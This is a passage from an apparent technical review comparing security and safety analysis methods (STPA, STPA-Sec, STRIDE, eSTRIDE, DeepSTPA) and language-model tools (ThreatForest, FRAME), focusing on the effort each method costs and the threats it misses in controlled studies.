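In *Enriching Systems Theory Based Cyber-Security and Safety Analysis Using Stakeholder Value Networks*, Sidhu and Moulton (2020) add a step at the start of STPA-Sec. They map everyone with an interest in the mine and what each gives to and receives from the others. They then rank these exchanges by how much a cyberattack could affect them and derive the list of losses from the highest-ranked ones. This could help with confidentiality, because STPA-Sec's later steps depend heavily on that list. Engineers thinking about a truck will naturally list injuries and damaged equipment. A map that also includes the data passing between the mine and the truck's manufacturer gives them a reason to list the theft of that data.

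## Effort and completeness in experiments and tool tests

Several studies have measured hours and missed findings under better conditions than the analyses of ships, cars and mines. Some had several teams per method, time sheets or a fixed list of correct answers. But most concern conventional software, and none tested STPA-Sec. The studies from before 2025 also measured people applying a method by hand. An analyst using a current language model may be much faster and may miss different things.

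### STPA against two older safety methods

The best-controlled test of STPA is a University of Stuttgart study, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). In it, 21 students used STPA and two older safety methods, fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and breaks it down into combinations of causes, so a fault tree looks much like an attack tree without an attacker. FMEA lists how each part of a system could fail, so it loosely corresponds to per-element STRIDE.

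The students worked in three groups of seven on a controller for train doors, an anti-lock brake and a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. Each group used each method once and saw each system once, so nobody could carry knowledge of a system from one method to the next. For each task they had two hours of training and then up to two hours to write safety requirements for the software.

| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
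|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA's leads in the first column and its extra time were statistically significant, although each figure is an average of only three group reports. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner define efficiency as time alone, and so conclude that the older methods are more efficient. STPA took 23% more time than FMEA but produced a 36% larger share of the requirements. It took 32% more time than fault trees but produced almost twice the share. STPA therefore took the fewest hours per requirement of the three methods.

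That would be an important result if the first column were reliable. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call it recall, but the three unrounded averages add up to exactly 100%. The sum would be higher if two groups had found the same requirement and the total had counted it only once. So either no two groups found the same requirement, which is hard to believe for a train door, or the total includes duplicates. If it includes duplicates, the column only shows which groups wrote the most requirements. The study doesn't report how many of the requirements were wrong.

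The second column is better evidence because listing near-duplicates doesn't raise it. But the classification into types drew partly on a scheme of control flaws by Leveson, who developed STPA, so it may have favoured groups using STPA.

The measured time difference may also be smaller than the real one. The published mean, median and spread for STPA are consistent with group times of 112, 115 and 120 minutes, so one group probably worked until the two-hour limit. In the boat study, STPA-Sec took 5% to 91% longer than FMVEA, and both Stuttgart figures fall within that range.

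The students reported no significant difference in how easy the methods were to understand or use, which is mild evidence against the view that STPA is more difficult. But they were looking for accidents. STPA-Sec is hardest where analysts need to know about attackers, and a student can write "the doors must not open while the train is moving" without that knowledge.

### What STRIDE costs and what it misses

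Scandariato and colleagues measured missed threats in STRIDE analyses by 57 students over three years. In the first two years, ten teams analysed a version of the digital publishing system without security measures. In the third year, four teams analysed a version with login and access controls.

| Average per team | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Elements in the diagram | 14 | 47 |
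| Person-hours | 25 | 74 |
| Valid threats per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 81% | 76% |
| Recall | 36% | 31% |

The rate of 1.8 threats per hour excludes the time the teams spent writing up the threats. With that time included, the rate was 0.9.

In the first two years, the average team found 21 valid threats, reported 5 wrong ones and overlooked 39. Even that result depends heavily on one team, which found 53 threats and missed only 2. Without it, the average recall of the other nine falls from 36% to 29%. (One shouldn't set these figures beside STPA's 44%. Scandariato and colleagues divided by a list of threats that applied to the system, while Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided by whatever their own students had written.)

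The number of valid threats a team found was not measurably related to the time it spent, and no particular threat was consistently missing from the reports. Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the checklists, with up to 16 entries for information disclosure and 20 for denial of service, overwhelmed the teams. If different teams miss different threats, two teams working separately would probably find a good deal more than one team working twice as long.

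The students rated the method as easy or moderately difficult and didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. They did worst on denial of service, overlooking almost three threats for each one they found. The delayed readings in the insulin example come from this kind of attack, so a STRIDE team might not record even the first half of that scenario.

In the third year, the four teams also wrote requirements for login and access control before and after the STRIDE analysis, which gives some indication of how STRIDE changes what people consider. Before the analysis, all four assumed that some kind of login existed, although their instructors had specifically asked them to address it. Afterwards they covered guessable passwords, sessions that never expire and fake sites. But some of the new requirements concerned a data store instead of the information in it, which Scandariato and colleagues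 attribute to the data-flow diagram. Four teams are too few to support a general conclusion, but the result fits the expectation that STRIDE is thorough about individual parts of a system and weaker on the system as a whole.

An easy remedy would be to examine the parts in pairs. Tuma and Scandariato (2018) tested this in the experiment mentioned earlier, *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, and found no significant difference between per-element and per-interaction STRIDE. They speculated that following a scenario from end to end might make a difference even though adding a second element had not. This seems plausible for the delayed readings, because an analyst who examines only the meter and the app still can't see that the model will act on an old value.

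Experiments on the other two methods are scarcer. Scandariato and colleagues describe one by Opdahl and Sindre, in which 63 students used attack trees and misuse cases, which describe how someone could abuse each function of a system. Attack trees seemed to produce more threats, but nobody checked whether the threats were correct. Scandariato and colleagues also cite Dhillon, who matched annotated data-flow diagrams against a library of 35 risky patterns, which is similar to using a catalogue. Dhillon reported, based on 30 industrial projects, that this approach found threats as effectively as STRIDE in less time, but published no supporting data.

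### Experts who start from the risks

Results from students may not apply to professionals, so the case study in *Finding Security Threats That Matter* is useful even though it had only seven participants, all from the automotive industry. They analysed an app that updates the software in a vehicle's control units through a Wi-Fi dongle. Three used per-element STRIDE. The other four, one of them a trainee, used eSTRIDE, in which the team first marks the valuable assets on the diagram and decides which security properties matter most. The team then follows those assets through the system and skips threats to anything less important.

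| | STRIDE | eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Threats documented | 27 | 13 |
| Valid threats | 12 | 13 |
| High-priority threats | 4 | 8 |
| Valid threats per hour of meeting | 3 | 2.6 |
| Valid threats per person-hour | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| High-priority threats per person-hour | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The eSTRIDE team found all four of the STRIDE team's high-priority threats and four more. eSTRIDE's reported productivity was slightly lower, but that measure counts all threats equally. The rates imply that the STRIDE meeting lasted about four hours and the eSTRIDE meeting about five, so eSTRIDE produced 60% more high-priority threats per hour. The advantage falls to 20% per person-hour, as the last two rows of the table show, because the eSTRIDE team had one more person.

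Measured in person-hours, the professionals were no faster than the students. They found 1.0 threats per person-hour with STRIDE and 0.65 with eSTRIDE, including the time for documentation, compared with the students' 0.9. The professionals' higher figure of three threats an hour was not per person, while the students' figure already was. The professionals do seem to have been more careful, since no one judged any of their threats to be wrong.

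However, the scoring had a third category for threats too vague to judge, which included 15 of the STRIDE team's threats, such as "the phone can be hacked". The eSTRIDE team also discussed eight of these, looked for a workable attack and didn't find one. With a more lenient rule, the STRIDE team would have had 27 valid threats and more than twice the eSTRIDE team's productivity.

With one team per method, the result could easily reflect the people involved, and some of the researchers had also developed eSTRIDE. It may still help show what a team would gain from STPA-Sec, because both methods begin with what the owners must not lose. If that starting point explains most of the extra high-priority threats, a team could find them by reordering a STRIDE analysis, without the 30 hours spent on the boat's control structure. The team would still lack STPA-Sec's prompts about timing and duration.

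### Adding the training process

None of these experiments involved a system with a learned component, and modelling such a component properly makes the STPA diagram larger. Of the 31 papers surveyed in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, only two modelled how developers had built the system as well as how it operated. The others could easily miss poisoned training data, for the same reason as in the insulin model and drone examples.

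The same publication proposes DeepSTPA, which extends the control structure to cover the stages of development, from data preparation through training and evaluation to deployment, and the layers inside the model. The example is a car's emergency brake, run by a model that learned from rewards in simulation. DeepSTPA adds unsafe actions during development, such as "the developer designs an incomplete reward function", and items inside the model, such as a badly chosen filter size in an image-processing layer.

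The DeepSTPA researchers rate the time, cost and difficulty of ordinary STPA as "low" and those of DeepSTPA as "high". These ratings are their own judgements, not based on recorded hours. Their baseline for ordinary STPA was someone else's published analysis of a basic emergency brake, so part of the difference comes from comparing a small diagram with a large one. They rate DeepSTPA's list of hazards as comprehensive and ordinary STPA's as partial, but don't count the hazards in either.

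Most of the extra effort is probably avoidable in a security analysis. Adding the training team to the insulin diagram, as suggested earlier, would raise the number of prompts only from eight to twelve. Including the model's layers is harder to justify, because a bad filter size is a design mistake, and an attacker trying to fool the brake will usually alter what the camera sees. Threat modellers can mostly do without that detail, though developers may need it to find out why the model fails.

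### Attack trees in nine minutes

Since 2025, tools based on language models have changed how much effort threat analysis takes. *ThreatForest*, which employees of Amazon Web Services developed, generates attack trees from an application's source code. It links the steps of each tree to techniques in ATT&CK and suggests mitigations. The tests used seven sample applications and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, so newer models might do better.

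The developers also had the same model do the whole job in a single session, without the ten separate stages. Quality scores range from 0 to 1.

| Average per application | ThreatForest | Single session |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9.2 minutes | 6.9 minutes |
| Cost | $7.78 | $1.33 |
| Steps in the attack trees | 240 | 87 |
| Quality of threats | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Quality of attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
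| Share of technique links judged defensible | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Quality of mitigations | 0.68 | 0.78 |

The nine-minute average is remarkably short, given that Schneier allowed months for work of this kind. It excludes the one application built around a generative-AI chatbot, because the timing run for it stalled. The developers compare the average with a "multi-day" manual exercise, but no person analysed the same applications for the comparison. They support the manual figure by saying that one session usually takes 90 to 120 minutes with several people present, and that larger systems need several sessions.

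Language models also did the scoring. Three raters with different instructions graded each item, and a fourth could confirm or lower the result. They belonged to the same family as the model that wrote the trees, so they may miss the same things. A model from another family re-scored 56 items. Its grades were within one grade of the panel's 97.6% of the time but identical only about half the time. Human experts can confirm or correct the grades afterwards, but the published scores don't depend on their review.

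If each step has one link, ThreatForest gives about 70 defensible links and 170 bad ones per application, while the single session gives about 55 and 32. Hallajiyan and colleagues assumed that a person needs two minutes to judge whether a vulnerability is relevant. At that speed, checking ThreatForest's links would take eight person-hours, as much as a two-hour meeting of four people, and checking the single session's links would take just under three. A team using ThreatForest would therefore spend about five more hours on review to gain about 15 defensible links.

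The evidence on completeness is weak. The developers report that the trees cover 98% of ATT&CK's tactics, but this figure relies on the same links, most of which the panel rejected. Without a reference set, nobody knows how many attacks the trees missed. The tool also produced exactly twelve threats for every application, whatever its size, so it may stop at a typical list length, as STRIDE-GPT seemed to do.

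The design also makes system-level scenarios harder to identify. To save time, ThreatForest builds the tree for each threat separately, so no tree can draw on the results of another. In the developers' example, one compromised account lets an attacker both steal data and gain further privileges, but the tool models this as two unrelated attacks. A chain like the one through the competitor's look-alike payment tool would be hard to find this way, unless the model happened to generate the whole chain as one threat.

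### A questionnaire and a list of known attacks

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) automates most of what an analyst does with a catalogue of attacks on learned components. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about the model, the attacker's access to it and the harm that different failures would cause. A language model adapts the questions to the system. The owner needs to know the system but not adversarial machine learning. The software then scores and ranks a fixed list of attacks.

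For each attack, it estimates how feasible the attack is and how often similar attacks succeeded in published research. It does this separately for digital attacks, such as altered image files, and physical ones, such as printed patches. If $F$ is feasibility, $R$ the success rate and $I$ the impact, each between 0 and 1, the risk score is

$$S = 10 \cdot I \cdot \bigl[1 - (1 - F_{\text{dig}}R_{\text{dig}})(1 - F_{\text{phys}}R_{\text{phys}})\bigr].$$

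In the shop example, a digital version of the doctored photograph might have a feasibility of 0.6 and a success rate of 0.8, and a physical version 0.2 and 0.5 (all values here are invented). The chance that at least one works is then 1 − 0.52 × 0.9, or about 0.53. With an impact of 0.7, the risk score is 3.7 out of 10.

The success rates come from a dataset that a language model extracted from research papers. Shapira and colleagues checked 50 records by hand and rated their accuracy at 0.8 on average. They also report strong agreement between FRAME's assessments and those of experts in adversarial machine learning across six applications, including an email security system. This is a better kind of test than ThreatForest's panel because the judges are human. But agreement on how to rank a fixed list measures prioritisation, and can't show whether the list is complete.

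The dataset is also lopsided. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications, and attacks on availability make up only 4% of the records. When the software finds no close match, it uses less similar attacks, so its estimates would probably be rougher for the shop's language model than for a camera.

The questionnaire is the greater danger because FRAME multiplies several answers to calculate feasibility, so a single zero removes an attack from consideration. If the maker of the insulin system answers that outsiders cannot influence the training data, data poisoning scores zero, even though anyone who can forge a patient's readings can also corrupt the next month's retraining. A good STPA-Sec diagram might have revealed that connection, whereas FRAME depends on the owner already knowing it. FRAME also needs new answers for each type of attacker.

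### Where the human work goes

Automation seems to have removed most of the difference in drafting time. SAMD took about three minutes to do work that would take an estimated five and a half hours by hand, and ThreatForest took nine minutes to produce a set of attack trees. The Stuttgart students took 22 minutes longer with STPA than with FMEA, but that difference hardly matters when any method can produce a first draft within minutes.

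People still have to describe the system correctly before the draft and review the output afterwards. None of these tests timed people reviewing the output of two different methods, so it is unclear whether the difference in effort persists during review. It may well persist, because a reviewer can probably dismiss an irrelevant catalogue entry in seconds, whereas an STPA-Sec scenario has several causal steps, and one false step can invalidate it. However, a few dozen connected scenarios may be easier to check than 240 separate links.

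Reviewers also catch wrong findings more easily than missing ones. In the first two years of the STRIDE study, the teams overlooked almost eight threats for every wrong one they reported. If the tools behave at all similarly, a reviewer who only deletes mistakes from a draft will correct the smaller problem. To find missing attacks, the reviewer has to repeat much of the analysis.
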